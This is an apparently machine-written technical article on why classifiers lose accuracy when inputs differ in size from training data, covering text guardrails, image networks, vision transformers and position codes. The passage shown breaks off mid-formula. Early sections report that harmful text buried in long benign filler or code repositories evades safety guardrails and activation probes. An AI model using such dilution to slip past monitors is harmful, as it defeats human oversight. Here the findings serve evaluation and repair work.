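# Classifiers tested on inputs of a different size than they were trained on: accuracy loss, detection and repair

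## What changes when inputs change size

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam. A learned classifier takes its rule from labelled examples, which usually span a limited range of sizes. Size means how much one input contains, such as the number of pixels in an image, words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in a text, or nodes in a graph. In use, the classifier may receive inputs far larger or smaller than any it learned from. This mismatch is called a size shift, and its effects range from barely measurable to near-total failure.

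A classifier trained to flag threats of violence in forum posts of about 200 words might receive a 20,000-word document. The document contains one threatening post, word for word, and 19,800 harmless words. The correct label is still "threat", but the document differs from the training posts in its length, the share of its text that supports that label, and the share that resembles text seen in training.

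The input has grown a hundredfold, from 200 words to 20,000. The evidence share, the fraction of the input that bears on its correct label, has dropped from 100% to 1%, counting the whole post as evidence. The familiar share, the fraction of the input that resembles the training data, depends on the other 19,800 words.

| Input | Length in words | Evidence share | Familiar share |
|---|---|---|---|
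| The post alone | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| The post copied 100 times | 20,000 | 100% | 100% |
| The post among 99 harmless posts from the same forum | 20,000 | 1% | 100% |
| The post inside a program's source code | 20,000 | 1% | 1% |

Counting the words requires only the input. The evidence share also depends on the task. If the task were to identify the document's language, nearly every word would be evidence. The familiar share is the least precisely defined of these quantities, because it requires both the training data and a definition of resemblance. For example, a hundred copies of one forum post consist entirely of familiar material, but probably nobody on the forum ever wrote a post like that.

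Some of these ideas have other names in older research on multiple-instance learning, where a label belongs to a whole "bag" of parts and the parts have no labels of their own. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, define the witness rate as the proportion of positive parts in a positive bag, which is the evidence share counted in parts. They also describe something close to a falling familiar share. A person can appear in a jungle or a spaceship, so no training set covers every background, whereas healthy tissue in a radiograph has a limited range of appearances.

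The closest real experiment to the 200-word post is *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), which tested 15 guardrails, classifiers that screen a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. The researchers placed short harmful samples inside neutral Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 words to 32,768. The fraction of harmful samples that the guardrails caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average. The harmful share of the text shrank as the length grew, so this test doesn't separate the two effects. When the researchers reran six of the guardrails with other filler, the drop was 41.3 points with chat conversations, 34.7 with source code and 33.0 with Chinese text. It is hard to know how familiar each filler was to each guardrail, but the loss clearly doesn't depend on one unusual choice of filler.

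### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most classifiers compute a score and report the positive class ("threat", "spam") when the score is above a threshold. Recall is the fraction of actual positives that the classifier flags. If 100 documents contain threats and the classifier flags 80 of them, recall is 80% and the miss rate is 20%. The false positive rate is the fraction of harmless documents that the classifier flags. If it flags 10 of 1,000 harmless documents, the false positive rate is 1%.

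Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) study this set-up in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their classifiers are probes, small models trained on the internal activations of a larger one, here Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe computes a number f(X) from a prompt's activations X, adds a learned constant b, and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1 with a function σ. It flags the prompt as a cyberattack request if σ(f(X) + b) exceeds a threshold τ, which they chose using short prompts.

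One of the probes averages a score over all tokens. When trained without long prompts, it missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks buried in code repositories, where prompts ran up to about a million tokens. Its false positive rate on long harmless prompts was 0.5%, so an operator who monitored only false positives would not have noticed the problem.

The short and long sets in that comparison contain different attack requests, so the long attacks may have been harder to detect. Another pair of results suggests otherwise. A probe that weights tokens by learned attention missed 87.88% of the long attacks when it was trained without long prompts, while a probe of the same kind trained on long prompts missed 1.34%. The long attacks were therefore detectable, and most of the failure came from the mismatch between training and use. The two differed in both length and evidence share,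 and the surrounding code may also have lowered the familiar share.

### Which kind of distribution shift a size shift is

Statisticians treat data as draws from a probability distribution p(x, y), the chance of meeting input x together with label y. The training distribution produces the examples that a classifier learns from, and the test distribution produces the inputs on which it has to perform. A distribution shift is any difference between them. The joint probability splits in two ways,

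p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y),

and the standard types of shift correspond to which factor moves.

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs p(x) change while the labelling rule p(y | x) stays the same.
- **Label shift:** the mix of labels p(y) changes while the inputs within each class, p(x | y), look as they did before.
- **Concept shift:** the labelling rule p(y | x) itself changes.

Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. No classifier could detect the swap from the pictures or prepare for it.

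A size shift can take any of these forms. Padding a text with neutral material is a covariate shift if the padding is in fact neutral. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran every chunk of Wikipedia through a set of guardrails and discarded any chunk that at least one guardrail flagged as unsafe. A text counts as harmful if any passage in it is harmful, so adding harmless material doesn't change its label.

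Many labels depend on more than one part of the input. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of a traffic jam, which takes more than one car. They also cite the sorting of photographs into desert, sea and beach, where a beach needs both sand and water. Widening the frame of a desert picture until it includes some sea therefore changes its label to beach.

The label "mostly positive review" behaves the same way. Suppose a review has ten sentences and six are positive. Adding four complaints lowers the positive share to 6 out of 14, or 43%, so the label flips. The labelling rule has not changed, so in the strict sense this is still covariate shift. But the classifier may have learned a different rule. If every training review had ten sentences, "more than half are positive" and "at least six are positive" give the same label for all of them, and adding more ten-sentence reviews cannot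 distinguish the two rules. They disagree on a 30-sentence review with ten positive sentences, which counts as mostly positive under the second rule but not the first.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call a function sharp if its output depends on a constant number of inputs, however many there are. The maximum is sharp, for example, because one item determines it. For a sharp task, the evidence share (the fraction of inputs that the output depends on) has to shrink as the input grows. An average depends on every item, so its evidence share stays at 100%.

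Label shift can make inputs longer on average without changing the documents within any class. *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks*, a 2025 paper on arbitration files that legal experts sorted into 18 classes, reports a median of 38.8 pages for expert opinions and one page for the class "Other". If the share of expert opinions rises, the average file gets longer, and length remains a helpful clue to the class. Length becomes misleading if someone adds forty pages of annexes to a one-page letter. If the office discards everything under ten pages, the mix of labels changes along with the inputs, but the labelling rule stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) classes this as mixed covariate shift. Any of these changes could raise the average length, so tests for shift have to look at more than size.

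Concept shift occurs when people judge long inputs by a different standard than short ones. For example, a moderator might remove a short post for one insult but allow the same insult in a novel. If the training data contained no long texts, it is partly a matter of definition whether the moderator is applying a new rule or a single rule that depends on length. In either case, the short examples contain no information about how length changes the standard.

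Even plain covariate shift is hard to correct when inputs change size. The standard correction gives more weight to training examples that are likelier in use than they were in training. Dive into Deep Learning points out that this requires every input met in use to have had some chance of appearing in training. If the training data contains only 200-word posts, a 20,000-word document had no such chance, and reweighting the posts can't make up for its absence.

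### The familiar share and the shifted fraction

"Ninety percent of the data is familiar" can mean two things. In a batch of 1,000 documents, 900 may be of the old kind and 100 new. The shifted fraction, which is the share of inputs in the batch that come from a changed distribution, is then 10%. Alternatively, each of the 1,000 documents may be nine parts old material and one part new, giving each a familiar share of 90%. The shifted fraction is then 100%, because every document differs from the training data.

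The difference affects how far accuracy can fall. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of old documents and 50% of new ones. In the batch with 900 old documents, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. Even if it got every new document wrong, accuracy would still be 85.5%. The 1,000 mixed documents have no such minimum, because a small unfamiliar part in each might change the decision on all of them, or on none.

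*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists the batch version as sub-population shift, in which the data are a weighted mixture of several groups and only the weights change. If training included both short and long documents, a change in their proportions is a sub-population shift. This is a much milder problem than having long documents appear only after training.

### Accepting an input and handling it well

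Software that processes a 20,000-word document without an error message may have read only the beginning. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) tested a language model that classifies news articles for economic policy uncertainty, and scored it by F1, a measure that combines recall with the fraction of flags that are correct. With a window of 256 tokens, F1 was 0.68 on the 986 articles that overran the window and 0.81 on the 54 that fitted. At 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, the gap narrowed to between 2 and 5 points. The paper treats these comparisons as descriptive because longer articles also differ in content and 54 articles is a small group. Still, if a threatening post begins at word 15,000 and the classifier stops at word 500, it processes none of the evidence.

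Other models take in the whole input at any size. *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose fixed set of parameters defines a function for every input size n, and examines when performance on small inputs carries over to large ones. This first requires choosing when a small input and a large one count as the same. The large input can be the small one padded with zeros, or the small one with every element repeated the same number of times. The choice matters because padding and duplication preserve different quantities. In the review example, doubling every sentence preserves the fraction of positive sentences but doubles their count, while adding neutral sentences preserves the count but lowers the fraction.

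The task determines which inputs of different sizes count as equivalent. A model must give matching outputs for equivalent inputs, and it must be continuous, so that similar inputs of different sizes get similar outputs. A model can accept inputs of any size n and still fail both conditions. Levin and colleagues fed untrained networks increasingly large sets of random numbers drawn from a single normal distribution. As the sets grew, the outputs of a network that sums over the elements diverged, while those of a network that averages them approached a limit, with an error proportional to 1/√n. Only the number of elements changed, so unusual values don't explain the divergence.

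Learning to work across sizes can also take far more data. In *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) prove that a problem that needs polynomially many examples at one size can need exponentially many across sizes. This is a worst-case result, and they also identify a condition under which polynomially many are enough.

Many size shifts do little harm. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trained one probe on number sequences of length 10 to 20 and another on lengths 3 to 40, then tested both probes on sequences shorter than 10 and longer than 20. The probes estimate a range for a language model's numerical prediction, and the test measured how often the ranges contained the right share of outcomes. The probe trained on lengths 10 to 20 did only slightly worse than the other. However, the shift was modest,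 and the extra numbers in a longer sequence are more of the same material rather than padding around the relevant part.

Shrinking an input, by contrast, can leave a classifier with too little evidence even when the evidence share stays high. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) examined the errors of a detector for machine-written text. The AI texts it missed averaged 177 words, against 243 for those it caught, and the most common length among the missed texts was 14 words. The human texts it wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, against 421 for those it cleared. Every word in a 14-word text may bear on who wrote it, but there are too few words to go on.

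## Images: resolution, object size and internal statistics

Enlarging a photograph of a horse from 224 to 448 pixels on a side quadruples the number of pixels, but the horse still fills the same part of the frame, so the evidence share stays constant. The horse also becomes twice as wide in pixels, and if the larger version comes from a sharp original, it shows more detail. Any of these changes could explain a gain or loss in accuracy, so a good experiment has to separate their effects.

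*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron et al., 2019) showed that a standard image classifier became more accurate when its test images were larger than its training images. This is consistent with the rule that training and test data should match, because the usual training procedure creates a mismatch in object size that larger test images partly cancel.

Most of their experiments used ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Such a network computes features from small neighbourhoods of pixels and repeats the same computation across the image, so it can process images of many sizes. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and measured top-1 accuracy, the fraction of images for which the network's first choice is correct.

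### Random crops make objects larger

The standard training procedure picks a random rectangle covering between about 8% and 100% of a photograph and resizes it to a fixed size, such as 224 × 224 pixels. This gives the network many versions of each photograph, but it also magnifies the contents. A rectangle that covers a quarter of the area is half as wide as the photograph, so an object in it appears twice as wide as in a resized copy of the whole photograph.

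At test time, the procedure resizes the whole photograph so that its shorter side is slightly longer than the crop, then cuts a square from the centre. There is no random magnification, so objects are usually smaller in the test images than in the training images. A check of the input size would miss this difference because the network receives 224 × 224 pixels in both cases.

To calculate how much smaller, take a square photograph with sides of L pixels and an object in it that is r pixels wide. A training crop has sides of σL, where σ varies at random between 0.28 and 1. Resizing this crop to K_train pixels gives the object a width of

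r_train = r × K_train / (σL).

At test time, the whole photograph is K_image pixels wide after resizing, and the object's width is

r_test = r × K_image / L.

Touvron and colleagues call this width the apparent object size. The ratio of the two is

r_test / r_train = σ × K_image / K_train.

The object's original width and the photograph's have both cancelled out. The procedure draws the area fraction σ² uniformly, which makes the average of σ

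E[σ] = (2/3) × (1 − 0.28³) / (1 − 0.28²) ≈ 0.71.

In common practice K_image / K_train is about 1.15, so the expected ratio is 0.71 × 1.15 ≈ 0.81, which Touvron and colleagues give as about 0.80. On average, an object is therefore about a fifth narrower at test time than in training, and a third as wide as in the smallest training crops (σ = 0.28).

Most cameras have a field of view between 40 and 60 degrees, so the fraction of the picture that an object spans depends mainly on its real size and its distance, and little on the camera's resolution. Once resized to the same dimensions, photographs from low- and high-resolution cameras therefore show objects at roughly the same size.

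### Larger test images correct the object size

If test objects are on average 0.80 times as wide as training objects, enlarging the test images by a factor of 1/0.80 = 1.25 should make the average widths match. For a network trained at 224 pixels, that means testing at 280. Of the sizes that Touvron and colleagues tried, 288 pixels gave the highest accuracy, 78.4% compared with 77.0% at 224. The table lists their results in percent for a ResNet-50 that was not adjusted to the test size.

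| Test size (pixels) | Trained at 64 | Trained at 128 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2 | 48.3 | 29.4 | 12.6 |
| 128 | 68.2 | 73.3 | 65.4 | 48.0 |
| 224 | 55.3 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| 288 | 42.4 | 73.8 | 78.4 | 75.2 |
| 384 | 23.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| 448 | 13.0 | 65.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |

Each of these networks was most accurate on images larger than those it trained on. Accuracy fell only slightly at first as images grew past the best size. The network trained at 224 pixels lost only 0.4 points at 448 pixels, twice its training size. A network trained at 160 pixels reached 77.3% on 224-pixel images, slightly more than the network trained at 224.

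When a random training crop magnifies an object, it also cuts away background, so the object fills more of the frame. Enlarging the test image from 224 to 288 pixels restores the object's width in pixels to what it was in training, but the object still fills the same share of the frame. The improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the object filling more of the frame.

The gain could also come from extra detail, because a 288-pixel copy of a photograph is sharper than a 224-pixel copy. To check how much the random magnification mattered, Touvron and colleagues trained another set of networks with crops of a fixed size. The accuracy of the network trained at 224 pixels rose only from 74.6% to 75.2% when tested at 256 pixels, and fell to 71.7% at 384. So most of the original gain came from correcting the object size, and extra detail may account for the rest.

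Training on two image sizes at once also tests the object-size account. In *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a smaller network, ResNet18, on 224-pixel and 96-pixel images together. Its accuracy was 1.6 points higher at 224 pixels and 0.8 points lower at 96 than that of networks trained on each size alone. The object-size account predicts this pattern. Adding small images lowers the average object size in training, which brings it closer to that of the 224-pixel test images. Objects in the 96-pixel test images were already smaller than those in training, so adding large training images widens the gap.

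### Averages over fewer positions

Changing the image size also alters the numbers that reach the network's final layer, the classifier. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer produces 2,048 feature maps, each recording how strongly one feature responds at different places in the image. The network averages each map and passes the averages to the classifier. This pooling step always produces 2,048 numbers, but each is an average over 4 positions (2 × 2) at 64 pixels, 49 (7 × 7) at 224 and 196 (14 × 14) at 448.

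An earlier step in the network replaces negative responses with zero, so an average is exactly zero only if the response is zero at every position. This is much more likely with 4 positions than with 49. For example, if each response had an independent 50% chance of being zero, the average would be zero 1 time in 16 with 4 positions and almost never with 49.

Real responses are not independent, but Touvron and colleagues measured the same effect. The share of averages equal to zero rose from 0.5% at 224 pixels to 29.8% at 64. The share above 2 also rose, from 1.2% to 11.9%, because fewer weak responses dilute a strong one. At 448 pixels, there were fewer zeros and the spread was narrower. Levin and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they fed random numbers to averaging networks, whose outputs settled towards a limit as the sets grew. Here, however, the final classifier learned its weights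 from averages over 49 positions, and averages over 4 or 196 positions give it values in different proportions from those in training.

Touvron and colleagues tried to fix this with a formula that maps the new distribution of averages back to the old one. The formula fitted closely, but accuracy hardly changed (78.4% at 288 pixels, 76.5% at 448). They suspect that a single correction for all 2,048 features is too crude, and that the earlier layers also behave differently at the new size.

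Fine-tuning worked better. It continued training on the same labelled photographs, at the test size and with the test-time crop, but updated only the classifier and the last batch normalization, a layer that rescales features to a standard mean and spread. Accuracy rose from 77.7% to 79.0% at 384 pixels and from 76.6% to 78.4% at 448. Retraining the classifier alone gave 78.9% at 384, so most of the gain came from the classifier.

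The method also saves computing time. Training at 224 pixels and fine-tuning at 384 took 151.5 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 348.5 hours for training at 384 throughout, and gave higher accuracy (79.0% against 78.2%). A much larger network, ResNeXt-101 32x48d, improved from 85.4% at 224 pixels to 86.4% at 320. The method needs labelled images and a known test size, so it suits a fixed camera better than a website that accepts images of any size.

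Small differences in size can also affect accuracy. When Touvron and colleagues increased the test size one pixel at a time, accuracy fluctuated and dropped sharply just after 256 pixels. The final feature maps gain a row and a column every 32 pixels, and at sizes in between, the computation can leave out part of the image's margin.

### Lost detail and mismatch

A 64-pixel photograph contains less information than a 224-pixel one, so even a classifier trained on small images will lose some accuracy. A network trained at 224 pixels fell from 77.0% to 29.4% accuracy, a loss of 47.6 points, when tested at 64 pixels. A network trained at 64 pixels scored 63.2% at that size. By this comparison, about 14 of the 47.6 points come from the lost detail, and the other 34 come from the mismatch between training and test sizes.

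The split is approximate because the network trained at 64 pixels also has an object-size mismatch. Fine-tuning the last layers of the 224-pixel network raised its accuracy at 64 pixels to 41.7%, recovering about 12 of the 34 points. Much of the remaining mismatch is probably in the earlier layers, which learned to recognize larger objects.

Images can also lose detail without a change in input size. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) shrank images to between 16 and 128 pixels, then enlarged them to the size each model normally receives. They tested 66 versions of models that match images to text descriptions of categories, using 15 datasets without training the models on them. One model, EVA-02-CLIP-B/16, averaged 69.6% accuracy on the unshrunk images, 65.2% after shrinking to 64 pixels, 53.5% after shrinking to 32 and 28.1% after shrinking to 16.

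The loss at 64 pixels was only 4.4 points, less than a tenth of what ResNet-50 lost when it received 64-pixel images directly. The models and datasets differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but it seems sensible to enlarge a small image to the training size before classifying it. Enlarging restores the expected object sizes and number of positions, though not the lost detail.

At 16 pixels, missing detail is the main cause of the accuracy loss. Pathak and colleagues found that many of the errors were still reasonable guesses, such as confusing a vulture with a bald eagle. Super-resolution software, which invents plausible detail, lowered accuracy further. With the image preparation that this software requires, EVA-02-CLIP-B/16 scored 25.0% on 16-pixel images that were simply enlarged, and between 8.8% and 20.9% on images processed with one of five super-resolution programs. Models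 built for larger inputs, such as 336 pixels, also tended to lose more accuracy than their 224-pixel versions, perhaps because the 16-pixel images have to be enlarged more to fit them.

### Vision transformers: more patches and new positions

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and process each patch as a token. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 × 224 pixel image has 14 × 14 = 196 patches, a 448 × 448 image has 784, and an 896 × 896 image has 3,136. The patch size stays fixed, so when a photograph is enlarged from 224 to 896 pixels on each side, each patch covers a sixteenth as much of the scene, and a dog's eye that fit in one patch may spread over sixteen.

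The model also needs information about each patch's position. Models commonly learn a position embedding, a list of numbers added to the patch, for each of the 196 places in the 14 × 14 grid. A 448-pixel image has 784 places, so there are too few embeddings. The usual remedy is to treat the grid of embeddings like a small picture and enlarge it by interpolation, which makes each new embedding a weighted mixture of those nearby. Neighbouring patches then have more similar position embeddings than they did in training.

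Bruce (2026), in *Spread Too Thin*, measured the combined effect on 11 public vision transformers, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. One version of the test enlarged the crop the model normally receives, which adds patches but no detail. The other resized the original photographs, which adds whatever detail they contain. These are the results for DeiT-S, a small transformer trained at 224 pixels.

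| Test size (pixels) | Patches, relative to training | Accuracy on enlarged crops (%) | Accuracy on resized originals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 1 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| 320 | 2 | 78.7 | 79.6 |
| 448 | 4 | 72.4 | 75.8 |
| 640 | 8 | 55.9 | 64.0 |
| 896 | 16 | 31.3 | 41.2 |

Enlarging the crops lowered the model's accuracy by almost 49 points, from 79.9%. The enlarged crops kept all the information and the same evidence share, so the entire loss comes from mismatch. At 896 pixels, real detail recovered about 10 points. The loss varied widely among the other models. With sixteen times as many patches, the largest, AugReg ViT-L, fell from 85.8% to 72.0% on enlarged crops, while RoPE ViT-S fell from 81.2% to 24.3%.

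Modest enlargement still improved accuracy for 7 of the 11 models when the originals were resized to give about twice as many patches as at the training size. The extra detail seems important. AugReg ViT-S rose from 81.4% to 81.7% on originals resized to 320 pixels but fell to 80.6% on enlarged crops. Larger objects alone did not help this model, although the new positions and additional patches may have hidden a benefit.

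Only 448 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs are large enough to supply full detail at 896 pixels, so even "resized originals" contain less new detail than the name suggests. ImageNet scores at 896 or 1,024 pixels therefore mostly measure how a model handles enlarged photographs.

Bruce also tested whether having more patches is harmful in itself, by copying each patch token 16 times inside the model and changing nothing else. This lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 6.1 points in the seven public models he tested this way. Most of the loss from enlargement must therefore have other causes, such as the unfamiliar contents of the patches and their new positions. Sharpening the model's attention (the weights that set how much each token draws on the others) can repair part of the loss without training. It raised DeiT-S from 31.3% to 53.2% on the enlarged crops, but in the median model it recovered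 only 23% of the lost accuracy.

The choice of position code can greatly affect a transformer's accuracy at a new image size. *Parabolic Positional Encoding* (Øhrstrøm, Cabral Muchacho and colleagues, 2026) compares transformers trained at 224 pixels with different position codes. A formula can calculate these codes for any position, so no interpolation is necessary. Neighbouring patches keep the spacing they had in training, but a larger image contains positions and distances that did not occur in training. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent.

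| Position code | 224 pixels | 448 pixels | 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sines and cosines of the patch's absolute position | 79.9 | 65.9 | 9.3 |
| RoPE-Mixed, a rotary code with learned frequencies | 80.0 | 77.1 | 17.1 |
| RoPE, a rotary code based on relative position | 80.3 | 79.7 | 42.3 |
| ALiBi, a fixed penalty for distance | 80.0 | 76.6 | 59.1 |
| LookHere, a distance penalty with restricted directions | 80.5 | 80.4 | 64.4 |
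| PaPE, a learned penalty that depends on distance, direction and content | 80.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

At the training size, all six are within 0.7 points of each other, so an evaluation at 224 pixels would not reveal that one drops to 9% at 1,024 pixels while another stays at 75%. Øhrstrøm and colleagues invented PaPE, so its lead needs independent confirmation, but the gaps among the older codes are also large.

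Rotary codes don't guarantee better accuracy at new sizes, although they have a reputation for it and *nD-RoPE* (2026) describes them as a more principled approach than interpolating absolute embeddings. Three of Bruce's models have nearly the same accuracy at 224 pixels, between 83.7% and 83.8%. On enlarged crops at 896 pixels, the one with interpolated absolute embeddings, DeiT III-B, kept 64.9%, while the two rotary models kept 56.9% and 49.6%. The models may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that interpolation is better.

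Some evidence also favors omitting position embeddings entirely. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) reports a version of the DeiT transformer that replaces them with a mask that weakens attention between distant patches. This version was slightly less accurate than the ordinary DeiT at 224 pixels and more accurate at higher resolutions.

Training on a range of sizes may reduce the problem. *What DINO saw* (2026) compares pictures of the internal features of several transformers. Only the models trained at multiple scales had features that distinguished an animal's head from its body at different resolutions. The paper gives no accuracy figures for this comparison.

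### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images, and many are designed to accept a wide range of image sizes. In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them on 1,200 questions, with each image at 12 sizes from 112 to 1,344 pixels along its longer edge. All the originals were larger than 1,344 pixels in both directions, so all 12 versions were shrunk. The researchers discarded questions that two strong models could both answer without the image.

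Accuracy rose with image size for all eight models. Qwen2.5-VL went from 36.2% at 112 pixels to 59.9% at 1,344, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 42.0% to 59.5%, and GPT-4o from 42.3% to 56.7%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the absolute scores are out of date, but the differences between tasks will probably last longer. At 112 pixels a street scene is still recognizable, but the writing on a shop sign may have disappeared. A straight line fitted to the results rises by only about 2 points over the whole range for questions about the overall scene, and by about 46 points for reading text in images, although the real curve for text is steep at small sizes and then levels off.

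Li and colleagues then separated the effect of missing detail from that of having fewer tokens. They padded 224-pixel images to larger sizes with a blank background, which adds tokens but no information. The starting scores match those of Qwen2.5-VL.

| Image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 44.5 |
| 224 pixels, padded to 448 | 44.8 |
| 224 pixels, padded to 672 | 45.3 |
| 224 pixels, padded to 1,344 | 44.0 |
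| 224 pixels, enlarged to 448 with super-resolution | 47.3 |
| 448 pixels, shrunk from the original | 53.2 |

Going from 224 to 448 pixels with real detail added 8.7 points, while padding to the same size added 0.3 and super-resolution added 2.8. Low resolution therefore hurts this model mostly because detail is lost, unlike ResNet-50 at 64 pixels. Super-resolution helped here, perhaps because a 224-pixel image contains far more detail than the 16-pixel images that Pathak and colleagues used.

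The padding results also test the effect of evidence share. An image padded from 224 to 1,344 pixels fills about 1/36 of the frame, yet accuracy fell by only half a point, which could easily be chance with 1,200 questions. Li and colleagues suggest that excessive padding dilutes the model's attention. But the effect is tiny compared with the 50-point drop in recall that Chen and colleagues measured when they inserted harmful text into Wikipedia articles, presumably because blank space is much easier to ignore than unrelated text.

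More recent models are still sensitive to how software resamples an image. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on images with 133 distortions of varying kind and strength. On MMBench, a test that relies heavily on the images, the worst distortion reduced the accuracy of each of the nine main models by between 26 and 34 points, and the largest losses came from resampling and geometric warping. How bad an image looked to a person was a poor predictor of the loss in accuracy. A mild glass-like blur, which leaves the image size unchanged, reduced accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while a severe reduction in brightness reduced it by only 1.6.

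Losses were much smaller on MMMU-Pro, a test of academic reasoning, where the worst distortion lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 14.5 points. But removing the images from that test altogether lowered accuracy by only 7 to 17 points, compared with 44 to 51 on MMBench, so the models had less accuracy to lose when the images were distorted.

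## Text and other sequences: new positions and attention spread over more items

Enlarging a photograph spreads the same scene over more pixels, but a longer text usually contains new material. This creates two problems for a transformer. Tokens appear at positions or distances that never occurred in training, and each token gets a smaller share of the attention because it is divided among more tokens. *Jet-Long* (2026) lists both as reasons why language models fail beyond their training length.

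Both problems arise in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different tokens. A head computes three vectors for each token, called the query, the key and the value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, which gives each token a score, or logit. Softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. A text classifier usually bases its decision on the final vector of a single token, so evidence from elsewhere in the text has to reach that token through these averages.

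### Positions beyond the training length

Attention alone ignores word order, so it would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same. A position code supplies the order. The simplest kind is a learned embedding for each absolute position, which many vision transformers use.

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, explain why learned position embeddings fail at new lengths. Training changes an embedding only if the embedding affects the model's output on some training example. If no training text has more than 16 tokens, the embedding for position 17 stays at its random starting values, or shrinks almost to zero if training uses weight decay, a standard penalty that pulls parameters towards zero. Either way, it contains no information about the task.

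In a small classification task, the input is a random sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 20, and the correct answer is the token just before the last one. A single attention head was trained on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 48. With learned absolute embeddings, accuracy was 100% at the training lengths and about 7% at longer lengths, compared with 5% for guessing. With a rotary position code, which depends on the distance between tokens, accuracy was still 83% at 48 tokens. The token that determines the answer makes up 1/16 of the longest training sequences and 1/48 of the longest test sequences for both heads, so the difference in accuracy comes from the position code.

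Interpolating the learned position embeddings left accuracy at chance, although the same remedy preserves much of a vision transformer's accuracy on larger images. Interpolation probably does more harm here because the task requires picking out one exact neighbour. In practice, many text classifiers with learned position embeddings never use an untrained position. RoBERTa, for example, accepts at most 512 tokens, so software truncates longer texts.

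Relative codes describe the distance between two tokens instead of their places in the text. Versions of these codes differ in how they behave at new lengths.

- **Learned distances with a limit.** The model learns a code for each distance up to a maximum K and uses the last code for everything further away. *Theoretical Analysis of Positional Encodings in Transformer Models* (2025) points out that such a model can't distinguish distances beyond K. Singh and colleagues' version, modelled on the language model T5, learned the task, but its accuracy fell to as low as 44%, partly because distant tokens shared a single code.
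- **A fixed penalty for distance.** ALiBi subtracts an amount proportional to distance from each score. The formula works at any length, but it favors nearby tokens. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, a word 1,000 tokens away loses 10 points of score, which multiplies its weight by about 0.00005. In Singh and colleagues' test, ALiBi reached about 97% when the answer was one token back, but only 11 to 13% when it was two tokens back, because the nearer token always had the advantage.
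- **Rotation.** Rotary codes are now the default, according to *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026). They turn each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position.

A rotary code splits a query or key of d numbers into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) gives the standard formula. For a token at position t, arrow i turns by the angle

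t × θᵢ, where θᵢ = Θ^(−2i/d)

and Θ is a constant, often 10,000. If the query is at position t and the key at position s, their dot product depends only on the difference between the two angles, (t − s)θᵢ. A pair of words ten tokens apart is therefore treated the same way at the start of a text and at its end.

Large distances can still produce angles that did not occur in training. With d = 64 and Θ = 10,000, the fastest arrow completes a turn about every 6 tokens, while the slowest needs about 47,000. In a model trained on 512 tokens, 16 of the 32 arrows never complete a turn, and the slowest rotates only about 4 degrees. At 4,096 tokens, the slowest arrow reaches 31 degrees, an angle the model never learned to use for that arrow.

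The rotary head could do well in Singh and colleagues' test because the answer was always one token back, a distance that occurs in every training sequence. At every test length and in every run, the head gave its highest average weight to the correct position. A classifier trained on 512-token texts lacks this advantage when it has to connect words 3,000 tokens apart, because that distance never occurred in training.

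A common repair is to rescale the positions. Dividing them by 8 fits 4,096 tokens into the range of angles the model saw with 512, but neighbouring tokens are then only an eighth as far apart as in training. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) argues that any rescaling of a trained rotary model has to compress the slow rotations, and that this shifts attention between distant tokens. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) adds that the training data determine which rotations a model relies on, so the same rescaling can work for one model and fail for another.

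### Why softmax weights shrink

In Singh and colleagues' test, the rotary head still attended to the correct position at 48 tokens, but the weight on that position had fallen and the head lost 17 points of accuracy. The simple curve they fitted to the measured weights gives about 0.87 at 16 tokens and 0.54 at 48.

Veličković and colleagues proved that some decline of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a head gives n items the scores e₁, …, eₙ. Softmax assigns item k the weight

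αₖ = exp(eₖ/θ) / [exp(e₁/θ) + … + exp(eₙ/θ)],

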